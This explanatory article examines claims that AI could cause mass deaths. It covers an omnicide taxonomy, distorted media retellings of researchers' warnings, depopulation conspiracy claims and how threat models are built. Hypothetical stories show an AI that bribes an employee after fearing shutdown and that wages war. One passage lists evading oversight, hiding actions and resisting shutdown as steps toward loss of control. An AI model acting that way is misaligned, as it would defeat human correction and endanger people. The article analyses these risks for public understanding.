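# Could AI Be Used to Kill Large Numbers of People, or to Decide Who Lives? Claims, Threat Models and Evidence

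## What people mean when they say AI could cull humanity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, recognising images, writing programs and, increasingly, planning and carrying out whole tasks. Researchers have argued for decades over whether it could cause deaths on a large scale. The argument reached the general news in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates spoke on American television of a billion deaths.

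"To cull" is a farming term for picking animals out of a herd and killing them, so it implies that someone does the picking. Some of the dangers people discuss under this word involve such a person, but others involve a machine that pursues the wrong goal, or deaths that nobody wants.

### Three claims in one vocabulary

People use phrases such as "AI will kill us" for three separate claims: that people will use AI to kill a population, that AI will itself kill people, and that AI systems make decisions about individuals, some of whom die as a result.

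Gates was talking about people who use AI to kill. In an interview that NBC broadcast on 27 September 2026, he called AI "powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths" and said the danger came from "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools", according to IBTimes Australia's *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*. He had in mind terrorists, hostile states and small groups that can now attempt what once took a state's cyber or bioweapons team. In this scenario, AI is a tool that may work exactly as its makers meant it to, and the person using it wants to kill.

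This claim also has a conspiratorial form. Conspiracy Watch's *Depopulation* explains that conspiracy writers use the term for an alleged secret plan by "elites" to reduce the world's population, and it lists the American broadcaster Alex Jones among the believers. Warnings about terrorists also attribute the intent to people, but they require evidence that AI would help a willing killer succeed, while the conspiracy claim requires evidence that the plan exists.

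Claims that AI will itself kill people are usually about AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts a system that answers a question and stops with one that chooses intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues without approval at each stage. A single instruction to the second kind of system has many more chances to have real effects.

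The claim also relies on misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The stock example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence, a machine more capable than any human, with the task of making paperclips. It turns all available matter into paperclips, including people, without being hostile to them. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor's commentary, retells the example and objects that it confuses intelligence with power. Paperclip factories need planning permission, and courts and protesters would get in the way. That is a good reply to scenarios in which intelligence alone is enough to kill people, but it is weaker where people have already given a system money, machinery and permission to act. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly treat access and autonomy separately from capability.

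Gates distinguishes misuse of AI from loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. He regards loss of control as the longer-run fear, and he told NBC that for now "we can turn off the computer". News outlets have been less careful. TMZ's headline, *Bill Gates Says A.I. Could Kill At Least A Billion People* (2026), presents AI as the killer, leaves out the people with ill intent, and adds "at least" to his figure. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, kept the figure, but the article's summary line quotes Gates on the weapon's unequalled power and stops before he says who would use it.

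Another kind of claim is about automated decisions that lead to deaths. An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people and so influences how they are treated. It can be simple and need not learn from data. Suppose an insurer's program predicts that a patient needs two weeks of nursing care, an employee approves the prediction without opening the patient's file, and the patient goes home too early and dies. Nobody intended the death, and the program did not escape human control. Such claims are in principle the easiest to check, because they concern past events and organisations keep records.

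The employee in that example is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. Someone can have this role without the time, knowledge or authority to reject the output.

### Who intends the deaths

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophy paper, reports that writers on extinction commonly separate accidents and misuse from AI systems with misaligned goals. This division is awkward for anyone who wants to know who meant to kill, because it groups accidents with murder.

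The computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman cut along intent instead. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They ask whether an intent to kill lay behind it. If so, they ask where that intent sat: in a state, in another institution, in individuals or in the AI. That gives five categories, and they wrote a story for each:

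- No one intends it. Robots take over most work, acquire legal rights and come to outnumber human voters and consumers. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, farmland disappears under them, and most of the remaining people starve.
- A state intends to kill. Governments guard their borders with millions of drones and program "red lines" into them. One crossing sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a world war that leaders find hard to reverse.
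- An institution intends to kill. Robotics companies and governments drift into armed conflict, and one company releases lethal pathogens while holding back a vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
- Individuals intend to kill. Small groups that want humanity gone rehearse their attack, together with their AI systems, in simulated worlds until they have removed the points of failure.
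- The AI intends to kill. A social media system, worried about being shut off, bribes an employee to steal the code of a more general AI. War follows, and the victorious machines later consume the surviving humans as raw material.

In the last story, a human stays in the loop almost until the end. By custom, the most capable systems may not act on people without consent, so employees carry out the systems' instructions. Critch and Tsimerman compare such an employee to a "rubber stamp".

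Critch and Tsimerman call the five categories exhaustive because either there was an intent to kill or there was not, and any intent must belong to somebody or something. If a scenario fits several categories, they assign it to the earliest one in the order above. Humanity must therefore avoid all five to survive, but this does not show that any of them is likely. They gave no likelihoods, as DV's Icelandic retelling, *Svona getur gervigreind gert út af við mannkynið* (2026), noted.

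Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill a few people and nearly everyone died as a result. They apply the same reasoning as the criminal law doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who means to murder one person and also kills bystanders can be held responsible for all the deaths as murder. "Intentional omnicide" therefore does not require anyone to want humanity dead, and in the drone war no government does. The rule also makes it harder to classify their story of unintended omnicide, in which machines kill violent protesters as "pests" before hunger kills most of the others, because someone could reasonably say the AI intended it. The categories may cover every case, but deciding which one a case belongs to still takes judgement.

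The two stories differ in who intends the attack, and this matters once other people repeat them. In the story about individuals, human terrorists plot and launch the attack, whereas in DV the AI practises in the simulation and then attacks humanity.

Critch and Tsimerman also list what they left out. They propose no solutions, because someone would have to hold any power to prevent omnicide and they did not want to argue over who. They set aside the benefits of AI and its other ethical problems, so their scheme covers a wrongly refused treatment only as part of an omnicide scenario. They also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case this last omission is a mistake.

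Some public claims about AI and population involve falling births rather than killing. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) reports the computer scientist Subhash Kak's prediction that AI will replace people's jobs, births will drop, and only 100 million people will be left by 2300. That would be a fall of almost 99 per cent from today's population of more than eight billion, far beyond the billion deaths that Gates spoke of. Kak points to shrinking populations in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, which show that populations can shrink in rich and industrialised countries but not that AI will drive the process.

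### How much is lost

Harm from AI can be as small as one death, as in the insurance example. A mass-casualty event kills many people, from hundreds to millions, without threatening the species. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, and forecasters in one study set the threshold at 10 per cent within five years. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death perhaps 10 per cent. A billion deaths today would be about 12 per cent.

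Extinction is the death of every human being. The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction* reports that when the interviewer asked Gates whether AI was powerful enough to "end all of humanity", he spoke of a billion deaths and said it is hard to "get to 100%". He was describing a global catastrophe, which he distinguished from extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive. People are scattered across the planet, they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt after institutions had failed. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors. Vermeer's sceptical opinion piece of May 2025, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, also argues that killing off humanity "wouldn't be that easy". Critch and Tsimerman's omnicide is slightly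 weaker than extinction, because "almost all" allows for some survivors.

The collapse of civilisation is a separate outcome. Societies could lose their industry, government and communications while large populations survived, and they might rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if people permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, in a way that destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse followed by a slow recovery would not count.

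Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future. It can't be measured in deaths, because people could survive it in large numbers and in comfort. It might result from many sensible decisions to let machines decide. Sienicki and Sienicki call it permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Handing over a task, or depending on a machine for a while, is not enough.

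They express the relation between catastrophe and permanent loss as a sum of probabilities. Let *C* be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *E* be any of the three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let *Q* be the chance of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

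If, to use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards is 95 per cent, the first part of the formula is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. The second part covers futures such as gradual disempowerment, in which no catastrophe occurs. Leaving it out means assuming that those futures have zero probability. The formula does not provide an estimate, but it shows why a high chance of disaster can coexist with a low chance of extinction.

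### Four public sentences, sorted

To clarify what a public statement means, it helps to ask who intends the deaths, by what means, on what scale, and by when. The answers begin a threat model, which is a full account of how a harm would come about and what could stop it.

Four claims can serve as test cases. The first is Gates's sentence about a billion deaths. The second is Coxon's statement, quoted by CNA, that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The third is a computer science professor's suggestion that AI could trick people into nuclear war, reported in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP. The fourth comes from *Elon Musk Reveals Elite Plan to Replace 120 Million ‘Useless’ Americans* (2026), a post by tuzarapost on the newsletter platform Substack.

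| Sentence | Who intends the deaths? | By what means? | On what scale? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: AI can "drive events that cause a billion deaths" | People with ill intent, named in his next sentence | Blank here; he mentions bioterrorism elsewhere in the interview | A billion | Blank |
| Coxon: AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Blank | Blank | Everyone | The end of the decade |
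| The professor: AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems" | Unclear | False warnings, then nuclear weapons | Blank | Blank |
| The Substack post: "the billionaires building the arks are already choosing who gets left on the shore" | Billionaires | Blank | Blank | "Already", with no end date |

Gates leaves the date open. He says that the capability exists now, which is different from saying when anyone will use it.

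Coxon's sentence is the most alarming of the four and has the least detail to examine. It doesn't specify whether "it" could kill us all because a machine pursues the wrong goal, because terrorists have a new tool, or because governments hand their weapons to software, and each of these would call for different precautions. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, which adds a probability and a somewhat different deadline, but no intent or means. The missing details don't make the claim false, and Coxon may well have answers that one sentence had no room for, but nobody can check his reasoning until he gives them.

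The professor does name a mechanism that engineers could investigate by checking whether an intruder can reach the warning systems and whether officers would believe what they saw. Intent is harder to settle, because an AI might deceive the officers on its own initiative or on a person's orders, and the officers would launch believing they were under attack. If the war killed almost everyone, Critch and Tsimerman's rules would put it under states, the earliest category that fits, because a state had launched weapons with intent to kill. That classification would omit the AI's part in starting the war.

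The Substack post names the people it holds responsible but specifies little else. It starts from a calculation by Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. He reckoned that perhaps 120 million Americans produce more than they consume and that a robot working around the clock could do the work of five people, so 20 to 30 million robots could match the country's output. tuzarapost's headline calls those 120 million productive people "useless", and the text moves from replacing their labour to "mass depopulation" without describing how anyone would die. The post's closing note describes Musk's figures as rough arithmetic about future capacity, and adds that he more often presents robots as an answer to labour shortages than as a way to shrink the population.

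## How warnings and conspiracy claims spread and change

The jump in tuzarapost's post from replaced workers to "mass depopulation" follows claims about a depopulation plan that people circulated for years before anyone attached AI to them. Meanwhile, researchers who build and test AI systems were warning that the technology could cause human extinction. The claims and the warnings have different origins, but they now share some words and numbers.

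### The depopulation story

People who believe in a depopulation plan have long shared population forecasts from an obscure website, Deagel.com. AAP FactCheck, an Australian fact-checking service, examined a Facebook post with screenshots of forecasts that the United States would have 65 million people and Australia 8.9 million by 2025. The post's author attributed the figures to a "major military industrial corporation", said they were unexplained and linked them to "future biological warfare". But Deagel's operators described the site as a "non-profit, built on spare time", and explained the figures in a disclaimer as the result of "the collapse of the Western financial system". The same table showed the populations of India, Brazil and Indonesia growing.

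The forecasts failed. In February 2012 Deagel predicted that the US population would fall to 248 million by 2020, but it reached around 330 million. The 2025 deadline has passed too, and the United States still has more than 300 million inhabitants. But a failed forecast can keep circulating if people keep changing the explanation. Deagel's table from 2017 mentioned only the financial collapse. In June 2020 the World Economic Forum (WEF), which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, helped launch an initiative called the "Great Reset", and Deagel later added that name to its disclaimer. The Facebook post added biological warfare.

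None of this involved AI, but in August 2023 social media users shared two videos as proof that the WEF wanted to rule through it. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that a machine that had mastered language could manipulate people, as prophets, poets and politicians always have. It would not need to "send killer robots to shoot us", because it could get humans to pull the trigger. Kulkarni (2023), a fact-checker at Logically Facts, compared the speech with a viral caption that read "we don't need to send robots to eliminate humans". The caption makes Harari's warning read like a plan because "we" are now the ones who could send the robots, while Harari had counted himself among the victims. It also called him a WEF adviser, though he is not an official there.

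In the other video, from 2017, WEF founder Klaus Schwab asked Google co-founder Sergey Brin about a future in which computers predict votes so well that "you do not even have to have elections anymore", ending with "Can you imagine such a world?" An Instagram user took the clip from Alex Jones's show and presented it as an open call for AI to replace elections. PolitiFact's *World Economic Forum's Klaus Schwab didn't call for AI to replace elections* shows that Schwab was asking a question. Neither Harari nor Schwab proposed killing anyone, but the clips gave believers a link between AI and a named elite.

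The word "cull" also appeared in news coverage unrelated to the WEF. Mo Gawdat, a former Google X executive, said on a podcast in 2023 that AI was very likely to think of people as "scum" because they are rude, angry and dishonest online. The Gleaner's *Artificial intelligence is likely to think of the human race as "scum"* (2023) carries a news agency's account, which describes Gawdat as convinced that AI "may think that it needs to cull people". His quoted words describe contempt for people but don't mention killing, so the word "cull" and the intention it implies came from the agency.

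By 2026 some writers had combined warnings about AI with conspiracy claims. In *How to Survive the AI Human Extermination Agenda*, Mike Adams, writing as Health Ranger, claims that "globalist elites" are "already preparing the infrastructure for mass culling". He says they would kill people by using AI to cut off electricity, fuel and food. He borrows a 99.9 per cent probability of extinction from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and calls it a "statistical certainty", though it is one man's estimate. He also borrows the idea that machines would kill people without hatred, because people use up resources.

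The number Adams borrows from Yampolskiy contradicts Adams's own story of a planned cull. A cull would need an AI that obeys its planners, but as Adams explains it, the number concerns a machine that is not bound by human morality, and such a machine would have no reason to spare the elites. Eight of the post's twelve references lead to NaturalNews, a site Adams recommends to readers at the end, along with HealthRangerStore.com.

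### Warnings from inside the field

In May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, as did Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicide. The statement gave no probability, cause or date, so people with quite different fears could easily sign it. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that hosts it, wanted to make extreme risks less awkward to discuss.

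Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was more accusatory in his September 2026 resignation post. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Constantin (2026), in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, reported that the post had more than 150 million views within days.

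Senior colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. A top Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers.

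Paul Christiano joined the argument the same week. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique behind ChatGPT, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quotes this in full, under a headline in which AI could "kill" most people. The headline omits both conditions and changes "die" to "kill", which presents the deaths as something AI does.

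In November METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and many forecasters moved their dates forward. A Turkish article, Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026), reported that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had written that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In the weekly newsletter *AI #194*, Zvi agreed that people might pass a point of no return in 2027 but thought that many had revised their views too far. He asked readers not to mistake such predictions for guarantees, and to be ready both for a very strange 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

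### Paul Christiano's lecture

Christiano gave the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. Wiblin (2026) published a transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, so anyone can compare his words with the retellings. Christiano described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. His subject was disempowerment, since he regarded a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if people lived. He also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly afterwards.

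He made several claims, with different deadlines and conditions:

- There is a high risk of a takeover within three years, and much of that risk lies in the later part of the period.
- There is a "meaningful risk" even within the next six to twelve months.
- If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the very fastest route.
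- For most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". He gave no date for this.

He also told the audience that no quantitative model or comparable past event could supply a number, and that any figure was a subjective opinion.

The claim about the people in the room is easy to misread, because the most likely cause of a person's death may still be unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener has a 30 per cent chance of dying because of AI, 25 per cent from heart disease and 20 per cent from cancer. AI is then the most likely cause, but the listener will probably die of something else.

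Antena 3's Romanian article *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* opens by reporting Christiano's warning that many people will most likely die in an AI accident in the near future. Christiano had used "most likely" to compare causes of death, but the article applies it to the deaths themselves and adds the timeframe. The Chinese headline of IT之家's *前 OpenAI 研究员：当前活着的人最有可能死于 AI 失控* extends his claim from most people in the room to people alive today, although the article below it quotes him correctly. He was speaking to a lecture audience in Toronto, which differs from the world's population in age, health and wealth, so the most likely cause of death may not be the same for both.

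Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, changed more. He wrote that AI accidents will become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", apparently by combining the undated claim with the one about six to twelve months. His first sentence said the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" were perhaps a coin toss, but Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless course of development. Wilkins quoted that condition two paragraphs later.

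Wilkins also attributes to Christiano an estimate of "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year people cannot live normally because they are "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. The estimate is probably someone else's. Wilkins places it between the coin flip and the remark that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, but in the transcript only Christiano's hope for a lower probability comes between them. Webtekno attributes the 20 per cent to Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. The 20 per cent also covers side effects such as wars and released bioweapons, so the difference between the figures does not by itself prove that they came from different people.

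The quotation spread abroad under Christiano's name. In Ukraine, 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) repeated it, along with the deadline of a few months. In Bulgaria, Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) added a caution that the 20 per cent is Christiano's personal estimate and not an official OpenAI forecast. Readers could easily take this caution as a sign that someone had checked the quotation.

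Webtekno names the more plausible speaker but treats the 50 per cent chance as the risk that humanity is completely wiped out. Christiano was talking about a takeover, which people might survive. Wiblin, who is sympathetic to the warning and begs his audience to act, drops a condition. He introduces the risk as perhaps 50 per cent "if we don't take significant additional precautions", but a little later he talks of driving it "down from 50%" without repeating the condition.

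Short popular articles can report warnings accurately. The Polish Spider's Web article *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) kept the definition of takeover, the admission that no model can reliably give a probability, and the separate time horizons of six to twelve months and a few years.

Sceptics' claims can also change when they are repeated. Antena 3 and IT之家 both cite an earlier Business Insider interview with the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Antena 3 reports that he sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, while IT之家 reports that he sees no credible evidence for it. These are different objections, because a scenario can be credible without any evidence that it will happen.

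### Nikola Jurkovic's letter

Nikola Jurkovic, a member of METR's technical staff, posted an open letter to his family on X at Thanksgiving. He wrote that, for the first time, he was "not sure that we will live to the next" one. He feared that an AI system could escape control and break into vital infrastructure, that malicious people could use AI to make biological weapons, and that leaders could hand too much power to machines.

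InKhabar's Hindi account, *2027 में Covid से बड़ी तबाही! बचा कर रखें खाना और कैश*, reports two probabilities and identifies them as his own estimates. He said that unless AI development slows considerably, the chance that humanity will be extinct or disempowered before the end of 2030 is comparable to a coin flip. He also estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027.

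Kumar (2026), in a Hindi slideshow, wrote that 5 to 20 per cent of people might not be safe enough to celebrate. Jurkovic gave the same numbers as the chance that a disruption would happen at all, so on his estimate it probably won't. Kumar's percentage is instead the share of people in danger, which in a world of more than eight billion means 400 million to 1.6 billion. That is about the scale of Gates's billion deaths, with a deadline only a year away. If the holidays of 2027 go ahead as usual, a forecast like Kumar's will have been wrong, while a 5 to 20 per cent chance of disruption will still be compatible with what happened.

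Kumar did keep the condition that AI development does not slow down. On the same slide, though, the coin flip became a simple "may".

People could also be unable to celebrate without being dead. Jurkovic advised his family to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking fails. These supplies would help people through a disruption, which he thought could be larger than that of COVID-19, but would be little use against extinction.

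An English-language report, *Worse than Covid?* (2026), kept the probability but reduced the range to "around a 20 per cent chance". The same thing happened to Christiano in 2023, after he told a podcast there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of a takeover with many or most humans dead. Futurism's headline was *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. The upper end of a range makes a better headline, but it doesn't show readers how uncertain the speaker was.

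### The charges of marketing and distraction

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing". According to the marketing theory, a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Critics had made a similar charge against the 2023 statement, arguing that AI companies profit when the public believes their systems are more advanced than they are.

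Coxon replied that he had left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he later pledged to donate his equity, which suggests he still held or expected some, perhaps from his time at OpenAI.

The views are also older than the share sale. Hinton and other prominent figures had given similar odds for years, and Christiano gave his 10 to 20 per cent while he was running a non-profit. This is good evidence that nobody invented the warning for the sale, though a company can still benefit from its staff's sincere fears. It is harder to see how Anthropic would benefit commercially from Hubinger's admission that it has no plan. Christiano also did not help his new organisation when he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

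Wilkins raises a related objection, asking why researchers who really believed their company's products could wipe out humanity wouldn't spend their days "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano said that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he hoped all the leading companies would strengthen their oversight. Someone who fears the technology might reasonably want a seat on the committee that supervises it, though others may think the seat lends the company respectability. Neither view settles whether the danger exists. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully. That applies equally to Adams, who may have a commercial motive, since he ends his warning with the address of a shop.

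Other critics suspect a bid for political control. In 2023 some worried about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. By 2026 there was another theory, that industry leaders wanted a slower pace so they could cut their enormous capital spending. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls such theories "corporate conspiracies", although its two authors are also sceptical of estimates of the odds of extinction. They would rather examine the actual pathways to disaster, including what governments and criminals could do with AI tools that have no will of their own.

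Some people who warn about AI have political aims and state them openly. Jurkovic asked for strict international rules and urged people to press their politicians for them. To show that a warning is a pretext, a critic would need more than this, such as internal messages in which executives call the danger invented while lobbying for rules that only their rivals would struggle to meet. What Hubinger and Marks wrote about their colleagues suggests sincere belief, though both work for the company in question.

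The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman objects that "this focus on AI causing human extinction is going to get people killed." In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by Shapira, he argued that AI can do serious damage short of extinction, and that people then get a chance to stop it. Shapira answered that he saw nobody at the AI companies with a big red button. The worry about distraction goes back to the 2023 statement, when critics including Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies "can manage multiple risks at once".

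In three survey experiments published in PNAS in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more in any case. This is strong evidence against the idea that one fear simply replaces the other. The experiments did not measure how governments divide their budgets or how security teams divide their time, and attention to one danger could still reduce attention to another in those decisions.

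## How a threat model is built and tested

To find out whether a danger is real, someone has to break the warning into smaller claims and look for evidence on each, rather than study the motives of the people who give it. A threat model does this by tracing every step from a source of harm to the deaths, including where the process could fail.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat modeling" implies an attacker, and some dangers from AI have none. A threat model in the wider sense need not include an attacker, but it must specify whether anyone intends harm.

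### The parts

Chin describes each danger in terms of a hazard, an event and a consequence. If the hazard is an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon and the consequence is mass injury and death. Slower harms fit this structure less well. Chin found no single event in the climate damage from data centres' energy use, and almost any incident could start a war when rival states are already tense.

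A fuller threat model has eight parts. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, an extortionist uses an AI agent to break into a chemical plant's computers and threatens to release toxic gas over the nearby town.

The source of harm is the agent's skill at breaking into computers, which the plant's own security staff could also use to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Chin counts such a capability as a hazard because it may or may not lead to harm.

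The next part of a threat model is intent. The extortionist may want only money. If the plant's own AI controller misread a sensor and opened a valve, the same gas could kill the same people without anyone intending even a crime. The precautions depend on intent. Chin's measures against deliberate misuse include identity checks on customers, while those against accidents include better accountability and investigation of past failures. Chin also distinguishes systems that succeed at something people don't want, like the extortionist's agent, from systems that fail at something people do want, like the controller.

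Intent and competence are two of Chin's seven dimensions. The others are whether humans or AI systems act, whether one agent causes the harm or several interact, whether causes follow a simple sequence or feed back on each other, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or a later side effect. Feedback is easy to overlook. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, one large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost $1 trillion of American share value, and prices rebounded in less than half an hour. Examining any one of those algorithms alone would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

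Capability and access are separate parts of a threat model because a skill has no effect unless the system has some way to act. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this need not be a technical connection. A system that only produces text can do harm if people follow its advice. Operators may also give a useful system more to do over time, so an initial restriction may be gone a year later. For the plant, the threat model should include whether the controls are connected to the internet.

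Then come the steps, in order:

1. The extortionist gets hold of a capable agent that will help with the crime.
2. The agent breaks into the company's office network.
3. From there it reaches the computers that run the plant.
4. It overrides the safety systems, and gas escapes.
5. The gas reaches people in the town before they can take shelter.

Barriers can stop the attempt at any of these steps. The agent may refuse, a security team may notice the intruder, or a mechanical valve may close regardless of what the computers do. But a barrier on one route may be useless on another. Training an agent to follow its user's instructions more faithfully would prevent some accidents but also help the extortionist. Barriers also depend on one another. For example, even if testers correctly find that an agent is dangerous, managers may still release it.

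After the barriers fail, the town's recovery depends on sirens, hospitals and evacuation. Recovery from a global catastrophe depends on whether the survivors can rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a lower chance of recovery does not always mean more danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and people would recover in nine cases out of ten, so the chance of permanent loss is 1 per cent. A new safeguard then prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes, which cuts the overall chance to 2 per cent but leaves the chance of permanent loss at 1 per cent. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent, even though the world is safer.

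The last part of a threat model is a set of observable signs that the route to harm is becoming more or less feasible. Risk managers use key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a system is becoming, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. A developer can set a rule in advance that links the two. For example, if its agent breaks into more than a stated share of simulated plants, the developer must either show that its safeguards block a stated share of criminal requests or stop the release.

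*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' written commitments to this kind of risk management against 65 criteria. The best company scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider can't tell when a company has crossed one. The scores don't cover what companies do in practice, which may be better or worse than their commitments.

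According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would still have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control of it. Testers can track each of these abilities. The article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but the article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously without human direction. These cases are evidence about some of the early steps toward loss of control, but much weaker evidence about whether the later steps would follow.

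### Multiplying the steps

If a route needs every one of its steps, the chance that it ends in harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × …

Here S₁ is the first step, S₂ the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given that", so the third factor is the chance of step three once steps one and two have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps at the chemical plant has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the attempt harms the town is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.1 per cent, which is much lower than the 50 per cent chance at each step.

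There may be other routes to the same harm. If three independent routes each have a 3.125 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.03125)³, or about 9 per cent. If all three depend on the same weakness and always succeed or fail together, that chance stays at about 3.1 per cent.

An analyst who forgets a step makes the harm look too likely. If the gas also has to get past a mechanical valve that fails half the time, the probability drops from 3.1 per cent to 1.6. An analyst can also make almost any danger look negligible by splitting it into many steps and giving each a modest probability, because every added step shrinks the product. Real steps often become much more likely once the earlier ones have happened, so each probability has to be estimated on the assumption that they have.

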